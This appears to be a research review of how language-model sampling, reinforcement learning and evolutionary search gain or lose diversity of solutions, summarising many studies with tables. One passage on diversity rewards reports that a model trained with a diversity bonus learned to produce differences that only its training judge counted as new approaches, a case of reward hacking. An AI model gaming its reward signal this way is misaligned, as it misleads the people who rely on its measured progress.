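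On the hardest MATH problems, three randomly chosen solutions per problem did no better than one (77.2% against 77.4%), while three varied ones reached 79.3%. However, the model's measured diversity rose only from 15.2 to 15.8 on medium-difficulty problems and fell slightly on easier ones, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from more varied output.

### Pools that cover more approaches

A controlled test in *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?* gives more direct evidence that variety helps a search. GPT-5.2 wrote several distinct plans for each problem, and a weaker model generated solutions that followed them. The researchers built pools of equal size whose solutions came from one, two or four plans. Because they chose the plans at random, each solution was equally likely to be correct in every kind of pool. The table shows results for pools of 16 solutions.

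| Model and measure | One approach | Two | Four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, majority voting | 45.0% | 51.4% | 57.4% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, Best-of-N | 46.5% | 51.4% | 54.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, coverage | 69.3% | 74.1% | 77.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini, majority voting | 65.2% | 69.6% | 71.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini, Best-of-N | 72.6% | 76.3% | 78.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini, coverage | 83.9% | 87.3% | 89.2% |

With Llama, voting over four candidates from four approaches (45.6%) did as well as voting over 16 from one.

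Some gain in coverage was predictable, because candidates that share a bad plan fail together. The experiment measures the size of that gain and shows that voting and Best-of-N can also benefit from the variety.

The test also favoured diversity because it included only problems with at least three approaches that a small model could execute. When GPT-4o-mini wrote its own plans, going from one approach to four raised its coverage by 2.1 points instead of 5.3.

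### Rewarding diversity directly

The same researchers rewarded Qwen2.5-3B for using varied approaches during training. Qwen3.5-35B grouped the correct solutions to each problem by approach, and each solution in a group of $n$ earned a bonus of $1/\sqrt n$. GPT-5.2, which had no part in the training, judged the results. The table gives the average number of approaches among 16 correct solutions.

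| Model | Judge used in training | Independent judge |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 2.03 | 2.30 |
| Ordinary RLVR | 1.70 | 1.79 |
| RLVR with the diversity bonus | 1.66 | 1.43 |

According to the independent judge, the bonus made the solutions less diverse than ordinary RLVR did. The model had apparently learned to produce differences that only the training judge counted as new approaches. Gao and colleagues measured the same kind of overoptimization in Best-of-N, but for quality rather than diversity. Two other versions of the bonus also failed.

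Diversity rewards based on wording or equations did no better. One method kept its textual diversity score high during training, but 81% of the later gain in that score came from more variation among solutions that used the same approach. Across three training runs, none of the diversity-aware methods clearly kept more approaches than ordinary RLVR.

### What reinforcement learning does to coverage

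Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, set off a long dispute about whether RLVR teaches models anything new. On mathematics, programming and visual reasoning tasks, they compared RLVR models with the models they were trained from. The RLVR models scored higher at pass@1, but the starting models overtook them as the number of samples grew. On one mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model scored about nine points higher than its RLVR counterpart at 128 samples.

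The base model's higher coverage at large $k$ probably doesn't come from lucky guesses. Yue and colleagues read the base model's solutions to 25 GSM8K problems that it rarely got right, and found at least one valid chain of reasoning for 24 of them. When they raised the RLVR model's temperature until its output was as random as the base model's, its coverage was still lower. RLVR had made the model almost certain to solve some problems and almost certain to fail on others, so average accuracy rose while coverage at large $k$ fell.

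Later work found similar patterns. *Flat-RLVR* (2026) reports that the base model again matches or passes a model trained with GRPO, a common RLVR algorithm, as $k$ grows. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examines 29 problems that a model got wrong under greedy decoding before training and right afterwards. The untrained model solved all 29 within 64 samples.

Zhou and Li investigated where in a solution variety disappears in *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside* (2026). They used Countdown, a puzzle in which the solver combines given numbers to reach a target, because a program can list every solution. In one training run, accuracy on a single try rose from 5% at step 50 to 29% at step 275, while the share of all solutions found in 320 samples fell from 34% to 11%.

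Most of the loss occurred at the first step. When Zhou and Li supplied an opening number and operation, the model from late in training completed a solution of that kind 21% of the time, compared with 2% without the hint. It could still carry out the other approaches but rarely started them. The untrained model found only 10% of the solutions because it seldom wrote a valid answer, so training first increased the range of solutions found and later reduced it.

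### Evidence that training can widen the search

In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) accept that coverage falls but interpret the fall differently. If a model solves a problem in one of eight attempts, its coverage at 256 samples (pass@256) is already close to 100%. Further training on that problem can hardly raise coverage, but it still concentrates probability on the solutions the model already favours. Between the 5th and 20th epochs of their run, pass@1 on two hard benchmarks rose from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

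They also found that some problems the base model had failed 256 times became solvable during training, although the model lost more problems than it gained. A few of these gains may be luck, since 256 failures do not prove that the base model could not solve a problem. In a second, more convincing experiment, training only on problems with no success in eight attempts raised pass@256 above the base model's. This training amounts to making the sampled mistakes less likely. Their method, BBG, gives such problems more weight in training. The table shows coverage on 500 MATH problems.

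| Samples | Base model | GRPO | BBG |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64.5% | 77.5% | 75.6% |
| 4 | 83.8% | 84.6% | 86.3% |
| 16 | 90.8% | 88.3% | 91.6% |
| 256 | 96.2% | 93.0% | 96.6% |

Which model is better to sample from therefore depends on how many samples are drawn and how well the system can check them. GRPO's advantage was gone by 16 samples, but the base model's higher coverage would help only a system that can recognize a rare correct answer.

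*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports larger gains. Its method raised pass@256 by 9.8 points on average over five starting models, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5. But before each round of reinforcement learning, a teacher model supplied solutions to a few problems at the edge of the trained model's ability, so the result fits Yue and colleagues' finding that learning from a stronger model's solutions widens coverage.

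*RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) provides the clearest counterexample. On one family of tasks, a model solved nothing in 128 attempts per problem, and staged reinforcement learning brought it to 100%. So reinforcement learning can take a model well beyond what it could practically sample before, but the usual recipes for mathematics mostly don't, and they often reduce the model's coverage.

Evidence is mixed on whether preference tuning, which trains a model on people's choices between answers, reduces diversity. Chen and colleagues cite earlier studies in which reinforcement learning from human feedback did reduce it. But Zhou and Li found no drop at the preference stage when they followed the OLMo-3 model through training. The entropy of the model's first calculation, which is higher when attempts begin in more varied ways, was 1.19 after supervised training, 1.27 after preference tuning and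 1.14 after RLVR, while pass@64 rose from 78% to 83%.

### When lost variety costs little

Applying RLVR directly to a Qwen base model cut the same entropy from 1.06 to 0.74, but pass@64 stayed at about 75%. A school problem in Zhou and Li's study, about how many cookies someone baked last year, shows how this can happen. The base model sometimes worked backwards from the final total and sometimes set up an equation. After RLVR, none of 64 attempts worked backwards and 53 used the same equation, which solves the problem correctly.

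Many easy problems leave little room for variety. *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?* found at least three workable approaches for 0.7% of GSM8K problems, compared with 49% of problems in the harder OlympiadBench.

For extra approaches to help, the model also has to be able to carry them out. The same researchers trained one model to try different approaches and another to write up one approach in different formats. The first was 11.7 points more accurate than the second on problems where the model could carry out the alternative approaches. On 30 problems where it could not, the difference was 3.5 points, which could be chance.

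Varied mistakes can inflate a Vendi score without adding to coverage, though they can help the correct answer win a vote. If three of ten candidates are correct, the correct answer wins when the other seven all give different answers, but loses when they share one wrong answer.

### Hypotheses for working scientists

Unlike mathematics problems, most scientific questions have no known answers. In *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) had 26 language models propose hypotheses for research puzzles from recent preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science. They invited the preprints' authors to rate the hypotheses, and 6,749 took part.

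Hypotheses from the 19 models without built-in reasoning resembled one another closely, even across models, so pooling several such models may add less variety than one would expect from their number. The seven reasoning models covered a wider range, and Bao and colleagues found no significant difference in diversity between them and the human authors. This does not necessarily contradict the narrowing under RLVR, because the survey compared different models and did not follow any model through training.

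The diversity result comes from embeddings, because the scientists rated each idea's novelty, feasibility and probability and their willingness to pursue it, but not how varied the ideas were. Bao and colleagues acknowledge that embedding similarity does not distinguish the objects in a hypothesis from its relations and mechanisms. Reasoning models could therefore match humans on this measure while proposing fewer distinct explanations.

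The survey found one such gap, in hypotheses that an expected effect is absent. Authors proposed these in 0.8% of papers, and every model proposed them much less often. In 91% of the cases where authors had proposed one, none of the models did. An embedding might barely reflect the omission, since "the drug reduces inflammation" and "the drug does not reduce inflammation" are nearly the same text.

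## Experiments on the loss of diversity under repeated refinement

If a search on the list puzzle collapses into programs that all remove small numbers, at least three causes are possible. Selection pressure may have eliminated the other approaches because these programs happened to reproduce more of the known pairs. The model may have a *preference* for such rules whatever its prompt contains, perhaps because they were common in its training data. Or the model may be *anchoring*, which means staying close to an earlier attempt in its prompt.

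To isolate selection, a researcher can keep the model, prompts and budget fixed and vary only how strongly scores affect which candidates are kept. To isolate anchoring, the researcher can use the same earlier attempts and vary how much of them to include in the prompt. If the model has a preference for certain forms, they should recur among fresh samples, even without selection or an earlier attempt. The preference should also lead chains of revisions from very different starting points to the same forms, whereas anchoring alone would tend to keep those chains different from one another.

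### Three hundred changes without selection

In *Mutation Without Variation*, Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026) removed selection. They had a language model change a program 300 times in a row and accepted every valid change, good or bad. They gave the model only the current program, the rules of the programming language and a one-line instruction.

The programs steer an agent around a grid. Their language is small and typed, which means that each slot accepts only one kind of expression, so an action cannot stand where a condition belongs. Gurkan and colleagues measured variety at two levels. The *program* is the exact code, while its *skeleton* keeps the control flow and replaces everything else with labels. Their example program carries out two instructions in sequence:

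| Meaning | Program | Skeleton |
|---|---|---|
| If there is a wall ahead, turn left, otherwise move forward | `IF(IS_WALL(FORWARD), TURN_LEFT, MOVE_FORWARD)` | `IF(PRED(DIR), ACTION, ACTION)` |
| Turn right until there is a resource ahead | `WHILE(NOT(IS_RESOURCE(FORWARD)), TURN_RIGHT)` | `WHILE(BOOL(PRED(DIR)), ACTION)` |

Replacing the left turn with a right turn gives a new program with the same skeleton. There are four tests, three directions and four actions to choose from, so 9,216 programs share this skeleton.

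In the main experiment, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite produced 150 chains, one for each combination of 50 instructions and three starting programs. Another 150 chains served as a control. They began from the same starting programs but used a classical mutation operator, which replaces a randomly chosen part of the program with random code.

In 87% of the model's chains, over 93% of the changes returned to a skeleton that the chain had already visited. The model's median chain visited about 10 skeletons, compared with about 143 for the classical operator. The classical chains also visited about 270 different programs each, while 71% of the model's chains visited fewer than 100. The language therefore allows many more programs, but most of the model's chains found few new ones after the first 50 to 100 steps.

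However, the control does not match the size of the changes. Random replacement can rewrite most of a program at once, while many of the 50 instructions were for small changes. A model that follows such an instruction will mostly keep the program's structure. Still, 300 small changes could have added up to a large one, but they rarely did. With five of these instructions, chains from the smallest starting program visited only four programs each. Chains from the largest starting program visited 155 to 241 programs but only four to seven skeletons.

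Gurkan and colleagues then ran 30 chains from the medium-sized program for each of four instructions. The table shows averages per chain.

| What the instruction asked for | Programs | Skeletons | Cycle length, programs | Cycle length, skeletons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploratory modifications | 269 | 140 | 4.0 | 3.5 |
| Minor but meaningful modifications | 52 | 6 | 5.6 | 1.1 |
| Slight restructuring | 44 | 16 | 3.4 | 1.7 |
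| A small mutation | 52 | 1.7 | 3.4 | 1.0 |

With the first instruction, the model explored about as widely as the classical operator, so it can vary a program's structure when the prompt encourages it. Few of the 50 instructions had this effect, and it was hard to predict which would. For example, two instructions that asked for structural changes led to 28 and 124 programs from the same start.

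The last two columns describe loops in the chains. A cycle of length one at the skeleton level is a change that leaves the skeleton unchanged. Among programs, cycles of length two were common, and one chain spent most of its 300 steps alternating between two programs. Other chains stayed among similar programs for dozens of steps, jumped to a very different one and got stuck again. The model had no record of the programs it had already produced. If its most likely change to program A gives B, and its most likely change to B gives A, it will alternate between them until it makes a less likely change.

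The results also varied widely among the seven models tested. Claude Sonnet 4 visited as few as six different programs and one skeleton in a chain. GPT-5 Mini with reasoning visited up to 301 programs and 225 skeletons; a count of 301 means that every change produced a new program. Reasoning increased variety in both models tested with and without it. But each model had only one chain per instruction, and repairs to invalid programs may have added variety for some models. Today's strongest models were not among the seven, so the results don't show how much those models would repeat programs.

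### Repeated paraphrases and image descriptions

Similar cycles appear when a model keeps rewriting ordinary text. In *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) had models paraphrase a text, then paraphrase the result, for 15 rounds. Each version tended to resemble the one from two rounds earlier. With GPT-4o-mini, paragraphs two rounds apart had an average edit distance of 0.20 on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1, compared with 0.68 for a direct paraphrase.

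In each round of this experiment, the researchers sampled ten paraphrases and selected the most probable one to continue from, a choice that favours familiar wording. The cycles weakened when they chose among the ten at random. The cycles persisted when they alternated among four models, which suggests that the models share some preferences.

Wang and colleagues also showed the model the previous version and asked for a paraphrase that differed from both texts. The model then cycled through three versions instead of two. Showing the whole history, as Self-Refine does, might prevent more repetition but would also give the model more old text to anchor on.

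Loops between images and text provide clearer evidence of a preference. Hintze, Proschinger Åström and Schossau (2025), in *Autonomous language-image generation loops converge to generic visual motifs*, had one model draw a picture from a description and another describe the picture in at most 50 words, then repeated the process 100 times. They did 700 such runs, using 100 deliberately varied descriptions at seven temperatures. The runs drifted far from their starting points and ended on a few recurring themes, such as stormy lighthouses, gothic cathedrals and palatial interiors. If the runs had stayed anchored to their starting descriptions, they would have remained different from one another. The program chains provide no such evidence, because Gurkan and colleagues counted repetition within each chain, not overlap between chains.

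The paper reports 12 themes, but this number is only a rough summary. The clustering method will divide any collection into groups, and it produced 14 to 20 groups when the researchers analysed each temperature separately.

The loop also loses information that program refinement keeps. Fifty words cannot fully describe a picture, so the image model has to fill in the rest, probably with familiar content. A model that revises a program is given the whole program, so it has less need to fill gaps. In a test of 16 model pairs, the choice of model writing the descriptions accounted for 13.6% of the variation in how much the descriptions changed from step to step, and the choice of image model for only 0.2%.

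### Hiding the earlier attempt

In *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, Verma (2026) isolated anchoring by varying what a model saw after its program failed. Three sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder attempted 378 short Python tasks, with up to eight retries per task. The table gives the share of tasks solved by the end.

| What the model saw when it retried | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the original task | 74.9% | 77.8% | 82.0% |
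| Also its failed program and a notice that it was wrong | 68.8% | 70.9% | 80.2% |
| Also its failed program and the test output | 68.8% | 73.5% | 81.0% |
| The same, with an instruction to diagnose the fault first | 68.8% | 74.3% | 82.8% |

When the model was shown its failed program, 33% to 68% of retries were nearly identical to the previous attempt, compared with 2% to 14% when it was shown only the task. The lower range is the baseline rate of repetition, and the difference is the effect of showing the program. These figures come from comparing the text of the code, so they probably miss many retries that kept the same approach but rewrote the details.

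Adding solved programs from other tasks to the prompt made no measurable difference, so longer prompts do not explain the harm. Diagnosing the fault before retrying made the retries somewhat less similar, but used 2.5 to 5.5 times as many tokens as starting afresh. Its small lead at 7B could be due to chance.

Anchoring reduced success more when the first attempts were worse. Across two model families, showing a model its failed program and a bare notice of failure lowered success by 13.8 points for a model that initially solved 20% of the tasks and by 1.9 points for one that solved 71%. Verma suggests that a better model's failed program is a better starting point for edits.

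Removing the failed program also changes the request from repairing code to writing it. Ning, Li and Yu (2026), in *Revision or Re-Solving?*, separated these effects by asking a model to review a real draft from another model, review an empty placeholder, or solve the problem with no draft. On 1,054 competitive programming problems, strong models did better with the placeholder than with a weak model's draft, so the draft's content hurt their performance. Scores were also higher with the placeholder than with no draft, by 25.9 and 42.9 points for the two model pairs. Since the placeholder contained no solution, this gain must come from the format or the reviewing instruction.

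With the roles reversed, strong drafts helped weak reviewers. On multiple-choice science questions, the content of weak drafts had no significant effect, perhaps because a model can discard a short argument more easily than a whole program. Ning and colleagues measured when a draft improves or reduces accuracy, but did not measure how many approaches it removes.

*Contextual Drag* (Cheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) measured how similar in structure models' answers were to a wrong draft they had been shown. The task was the Game of 24, in which a player combines four numbers with arithmetic to make 24. Each answer can be drawn as a tree, and the difference between two answers is the number of edits needed to turn one tree into the other. After seeing a wrong draft, models gave answers that were closer to it than the answers they gave without a draft. This happened even when the prompt stated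 that the draft was wrong.

The effect on accuracy was much smaller for stronger models. On 13 problems from the 2025 AIME competition, one wrong draft lowered GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy from 51.9% to 18.8%, but it lowered Gemini 3 Pro's only from 94.2% to 90.4%. Cheng and colleagues also trained GPT-OSS-20B to start over when it found an error in a draft. This training helped it handle wrong drafts better, but it made less use of correct ones.

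### When scores choose the parents

Full searches combine these tendencies with selection. Yu, Yang and Fan (2026), in *Heuristic Search as Language-Guided Program Optimization*, studied systems that evolve heuristics, programs that find good but not necessarily optimal solutions to hard problems. One system, ReEvo, uses written reflections as well as scores to guide new heuristics. The paper reports that ReEvo was strong at local refinement but prone to *mode collapse*, because it kept elaborating a few high-scoring heuristics.

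One modified version of ReEvo chooses parents and survivors differently. It records each heuristic's scores on the individual training problems and favours pairs of parents that score well on different problems. It always keeps some of the best heuristics and fills the remaining places by a random draw that favours both high scores and difference from the rest. On a delivery-routing task, this raised ReEvo's result by about 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1 that combines solution quality with the share of problems solved validly, while two other systems gained less.

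This is good evidence that choosing distinct parents helped ReEvo on that task, but weaker evidence about what caused the collapse. Yu and colleagues describe the collapse without reporting how many distinct heuristics survived over time. They also changed both parent selection and survivor selection at once. ReEvo's prompts include the parents' code, so anchoring could also have contributed. In theory, even mild selection concentrates a population over many rounds, but testing this in ReEvo would require varying only the selection pressure.

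The chains without selection cannot answer the question either, because selection can move a search into a recurring form or out of one. Suppose a model tends to alternate between two programs. If both score badly, a search that keeps better candidates will choose other parents and waste only the few calls that produced the repeats. If both score well, the search will keep giving them back to the model. Gurkan and colleagues leave the interaction between selection and repetition as an open question.

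They also never ran the programs. Replacing a left turn with a right turn keeps the skeleton but may turn a failing agent into a working one. Two different skeletons may also produce the same behaviour. If a search already has the right skeleton, it should keep it and try different details.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?* that successful searches did narrow in this way. They ran the same evolutionary search with 15 models on eight tasks, choosing parents from the top 20% of candidates. On a route-planning task with 60 cities, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Mistral 7B scored similarly without search. During the search, Gemini's candidates became concentrated in one region and kept improving, while Mistral's remained scattered and improved little.

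Across all the runs, how often a model's candidates improved on the best score so far predicted its final result well, but their average novelty did not. Novel candidates made an improvement more likely only when the population was already concentrated. Larger edits correlated with worse results, but this correlation disappeared once the researchers accounted for how often a candidate improved on its parents. So large edits may be harmful mainly because they succeed less often.

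Some of the narrowing may be a result of success rather than its cause. When a model finds improvements, they are selected as parents, and the population becomes concentrated around them. Zhang and colleagues tested the causal claim by having a model that was worse at refinement write some of the candidates. Results dropped sharply on route planning and bin packing, but the drop was less consistent on a summarization task. The substitute model may also have been worse in other ways. The searches ran for only 30 generations at one selection pressure, and most improvements came early, so the searches may have ended before a shortage of new approaches could do much harm.

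## Trials of prompts, decoding methods and populations that preserve diversity

### Raising the temperature

The easiest way to get more varied hypotheses is to raise the sampling temperature. In *Generating Diverse Hypotheses for Inductive Reasoning*, Lee, Koh and colleagues (2025) measured how well this works on puzzles like the list puzzle. GPT-4o-mini wrote each rule in words and then as a Python program. Programs that gave the same outputs for the same inputs counted as one hypothesis, regardless of wording.

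The next table shows the average number of different hypotheses at temperature 1 on puzzles that the model failed to solve.

| Programs drawn | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different hypotheses | 1.40 | 1.79 | 2.92 | 4.56 | 7.89 |

About three quarters of the 32 programs repeated a hypothesis that the model had already tried.

Lee and colleagues then varied the temperature from 0 to 2. The number of different hypotheses rose until the temperature reached about 1.33. At 1.67 and above, many responses no longer contained a readable program. Such a decline can be abrupt. If each token has a 0.1% chance of breaking the program, a 200-token program will be intact 82% of the time, but if the chance is 1%, this falls to 13%.

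At the two highest temperatures, Lee and colleagues therefore added *top-p sampling*, which limits each step to the most likely tokens that together hold 95% of the probability. This eliminated the unreadable responses. But it also removed many of the unlikely tokens that a high temperature is meant to include, and the model produced no more hypotheses than at a temperature of 1.33.

Accuracy stopped improving earlier, at a temperature of 1. Between 1 and 1.33, the model still wrote valid programs and tried more hypotheses, but the extra hypotheses did not solve more puzzles.

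A high temperature can also make a model fail problems it usually solves. *Certain Head, Uncertain Tail* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested two models on competition problems that each model solved in at least four of five attempts. Raising the temperature from 0.7 to 1.3, with looser limits on unlikely tokens, lowered the models' success rates on these problems by 2.6 and 2.1 percentage points.

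### Listing concepts before writing hypotheses

Lee and colleagues propose a different source of variety, which they call Mixture of Concepts. A model rarely repeats itself within one list, because it sees the earlier items while it writes the next. The method uses this as follows:

1. Ask the model for a list of different concepts that might help to explain the examples.
2. Put each concept into a separate prompt as a hint.
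3. Have the model write a rule and a program from each prompt.
4. Submit a program that reproduces all the examples.

In one of their examples, the correct rule returns the length of a list. The hint "arithmetic operations" led to a program that halves the sum of the list, and the hint "counting or length-based operations" led to the correct program.

The table compares independent sampling (first number) with Mixture of Concepts (second number), averaged over four sets of puzzles and programming tasks. The first two result columns are for eight programs per problem, and the last is for one program generated with greedy decoding.

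| Model | Different hypotheses | Accuracy, eight programs | Accuracy, one program |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 4.21, 4.58 | 39.2%, 43.7% | 26.8%, 30.8% |
| GPT-4o | 4.12, 4.71 | 47.6%, 50.9% | 36.0%, 34.8% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 4.58, 5.58 | 39.6%, 44.6% | 27.5%, 28.0% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 3.81, 4.53 | 43.7%, 47.8% | 29.5%, 30.4% |

These figures are the accuracies of submitted programs, so final quality rose along with diversity. The last column tests whether naming a concept just makes the model reason better. Lee and colleagues conclude that most of the gain came from diversity, which is consistent with the results for three of the models. But GPT-4o-mini gained 4.0 points with a single program and 4.5 with eight, so better reasoning could explain nearly all of its improvement.

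With 32 programs from GPT-4o-mini, trying 16 concepts twice each scored highest, at 52.0%. Trying eight concepts four times each scored 48.9%, trying 32 concepts once each scored 47.8%, and independent sampling scored 45.4%. If a good concept fails because of a coding mistake, a second attempt can still succeed.

The method needs slightly longer prompts and one extra call for the list. Its weakness is that a bad hint commits a program to a bad idea. On small grid puzzles, Llama's accuracy fell from 9.2% to 7.7%.

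### Coordinated outlines for mathematics

GuidedSampling, which Handa and colleagues introduced in 2025, also collects ideas first. The model generates about five different concepts for solving a problem, one at a time, then writes full solutions guided by these concepts.

In September 2026, Wu, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Planned Test-Time Scaling with Coordinated Reasoning Paths*, simplified the first stage and made it trainable. Their method divides the work between a planner and an executor:

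1. The planner writes four solution outlines in a single pass.
2. The executor writes one full solution for each outline, without seeing the other outlines.
3. The two stages repeat until there are enough solutions, 64 in the main tests.

The planner is a base model and the executor is a reasoning model. When Wu and colleagues tried reasoning models as planners, the models tended to settle on one strategy and start solving the problem.

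In a second version, reinforcement learning trains the planner, rewarding it whenever at least one of the four solutions is correct. The executor may write only 4,000 tokens during training, compared with 10,000 in the tests. With the full allowance, the executor could often abandon a poor outline and solve the problem anyway, which rewarded the planner for the poor outline. Training with 10,000 tokens lowered coverage at 64 samples by 7.8 points.

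The table shows coverage on 90 problems from three years of the AIME competition, with a planner and an executor of the same size.

| Executor and method | 1 solution | 4 solutions | 64 solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, independent | 25.4% | 38.9% | 53.3% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, untrained planner | 25.2% | 39.5% | 57.8% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, trained planner | 27.5% | 41.1% | 62.2% |
| Qwen3-4B, independent | 37.2% | 49.4% | 65.6% |
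| Qwen3-4B, untrained planner | 31.6% | 49.8% | 66.7% |
| Qwen3-4B, trained planner | 39.8% | 53.1% | 70.0% |

Across five benchmarks, the trained planner raised coverage at 64 solutions by an average of 6.4 points for the smaller model and 3.6 for the larger one. It also beat GuidedSampling at both sizes. With 32 solutions, it surpassed independent sampling with 64.

Wu and colleagues give one reason why coordination can help. If each of $k$ solutions is correct with probability $p$ and the planner could ensure that no two are ever correct at once, coverage would be $kp$, up to 100%. For $p=0.25$ and $k=4$, coverage would be 100%, compared with 68% for independent solutions.

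This cannot explain the gains in the table, though. The planner coordinates only four solutions at a time, and after 16 separate groups of four, perfect coordination would add at most about 1.3 points on any problem if $p$ stayed the same. The untrained planner added 4.5 points with the smaller model, so its outlines must have raised $p$ on some hard problems, probably by starting the executor on approaches it rarely picks. Since average success with one solution did not rise, the outlines must also have lowered $p$ on other problems. This was a poor tradeoff with the larger model, where the untrained planner lowered single-solution success by 5.6 points and added only one solved problem with 64 solutions.

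The executor followed its outline in about 70% of cases. Asking for more than four to eight outlines at once brought no consistent benefit. The budgets were equal in the number of solutions, but they did not include training the planner. Wu and colleagues also measured only coverage, so it is unknown how many of the extra correct solutions a realistic selector would submit.

### Randomness inside the model

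Chen and colleagues, who measured the damage from high temperatures, add randomness earlier in the computation. Their method, Expert-Sample, works on *mixture-of-experts* models. Each layer contains many small networks, called experts, and a router picks a few of them to process each token. Qwen3-30B-A3B has 128 experts per layer and uses the eight with the highest router scores.

When Chen and colleagues halved the number of active experts in five models, accuracy with greedy decoding barely changed. But in the two models they examined further, coverage over many samples fell substantially. This may be because the router's scores drop steeply over the first few ranks but are almost level from the fifth expert to the 32nd, so the choice of the last few experts is nearly arbitrary.

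For Qwen3-30B-A3B, Expert-Sample keeps the top five experts at every layer and draws the other three at random from those ranked 6th to 32nd, with higher-scoring experts more likely to be chosen. It leaves the temperature at its normal setting.

On the problems that models usually solved, success fell by at most 0.1 points. Qwen3-30B-A3B failed 13 competition problems in all 32 normal attempts. It solved four of these in 32 attempts with Expert-Sample, and one at the higher temperature. A second run of normal sampling might also have solved some, so the higher temperature is the fairer comparison.

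Final answers also improved. Over four models and five benchmarks, Best-of-N with 32 candidates gained 4.3 points on average, and a vote weighted by reward-model scores gained 3.2. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, Qwen's coverage rose from 85.4% to 91.9% and its Best-of-N accuracy from 59.1% to 62.6%. The accuracy gain is better evidence, because the questions are multiple-choice and guessing alone produces high coverage.

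Expert-Sample changed generation speed by less than 1%. It requires a model with many experts per layer and access to that model's internals. Users cannot control which approaches appear, as they can with a list of concepts or outlines.

### Varying starting points and directions of change

Scattered Forest Search brings prompted variety into refinement. Light, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *SFS*, observed that a model asked several times to revise the same program tends to produce similar revisions. Their method changes the prompts at three points:

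- It starts from several programs, each written under a different instruction, such as to favour speed or readability.
- Before revising a program, the model lists several directions of change, and each revision carries out one of them.
- After each revision, the model notes whether the direction helped, and later prompts include these notes.

A tree-search rule chooses the next direction $d$ for a program $s$ by the highest value of

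$$\hat Q(s,d)+c\sqrt{\frac{\ln \sum_b n(s,b)}{n(s,d)}}.$$

Here $\hat Q$ estimates how good a program the direction leads to, $n$ counts how often the search has tried that direction, and $c$ sets the weight on exploration. The search therefore tries an untested direction even when another has done well. It uses the same rule to choose the starting program.

Light and colleagues mostly used GPT-3.5, so the scores are far below those of current models. They also tested varied starting instructions without refinement. For each method in the table, they generated ten programs per HumanEval problem and used tests written by the model to choose one.

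| Method | At least one program correct | Submitted program correct |
|---|---|---|
| The same prompt ten times | 75.0% | 72.5% |
| Lines from a nonsense poem added to the prompt | 81.9% | 74.4% |
| Different coding styles | 88.1% | 79.4% |
| Different engineer personalities | 87.5% | 81.9% |
| Full Scattered Forest Search | 89.0% | 82.5% |

Telling the model to be "an innovator" or "a perfectionist" worked almost as well as the full search. Judged by submitted answers, the full search solved one more problem out of 164.

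Much of the added coverage can be lost during selection. On 200 APPS problems, the full search found a correct program for 19 more problems than Best-of-N did but submitted a correct one for only two more. The model's tests were often wrong and could not identify all the correct programs that the search had found. The budget of ten programs also does not count the calls that propose directions and write notes, although Light and colleagues report that the search stayed ahead on HumanEval when they counted output tokens.

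### Islands, grids and mixed models

Evolutionary searches can preserve diversity by how they store candidates. In an *island* model, several populations evolve separately, so an approach that dies out in one can survive in another. The populations occasionally exchange members, which is called *migration*.

*MAP-Elites* replaces the single ranking with a grid. The designer of the search chooses a few measurable traits and divides each into ranges, and the search keeps only the best candidate in each cell. In the list puzzle, one cell could hold the best rule based on position and another the best rule based on size. Rules about small numbers could then never displace the rule about position, however many the model wrote.

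*DEI* (Donaghy and Rastogi, 2026) combined both ideas with a mixture of language models. Its task was Core War, a game in which programs called warriors try to crash one another in simulated memory. One axis of the grid combined a warrior's length with its survival time, and the other measured how much memory it touched.

Four searches ran at once, each with its own grid and model: GPT-5.4-mini, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Claude Haiku 4.5. After each round, every search sent its best warrior to the others, where it joined the opponents and could fill an empty cell in the grid. Together, the four searches made about as many model calls as one search working alone.

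| Arrangement | Cells filled after merging the grids |
|---|---|
| One search | 63.0% |
| Four searches with the same model | 59.0% |
| Four searches with different models | 80.6% |

Mixing models widened the range, but running more searches with one model did not. By contrast, in the hypotheses that Bao and colleagues collected for working scientists, different models without built-in reasoning produced much the same ideas. AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's evolutionary coding system, also mixes models, but it pairs a large and a small one from the same family to balance quality and speed.

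The evidence on quality is weaker. Donaghy and Rastogi tested the best warriors against opponents written by people. For each of the four models, the mixed arrangement beat the stronger of the two alternatives by 1.7 to 6.7 points, but these leads were no larger than the standard deviation between runs. They also add up the fitness of all the warriors in a grid, but they contradict themselves about which arrangement had the highest total at the end. Fitness also depends on the opponents, which differed between arrangements.

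A grid preserves useful diversity only if its traits separate different ideas. If the designer had chosen code length for the list puzzle, the grid would have kept long and short versions of the same wrong idea. Mixing models can change the cost of a search, because calls to different models have different prices.

### Hot and cold populations

Wang and colleagues adapted EvoDiverse from *parallel tempering*, a sampling method from physics. The search keeps two populations, a "cold" one under strong selection and a "hot" one under weak selection. In the version for molecules, the three best candidates always survive, and the other survivors are drawn with probability proportional to $s^\beta$, where $s$ is a candidate's score and $\beta$ is 0.8 in the cold population and 0.2 in the hot one. Among these others, a molecule that scores twice as high as another is therefore 1.74 times as likely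 to be drawn in the cold population and 1.15 times as likely in the hot one.

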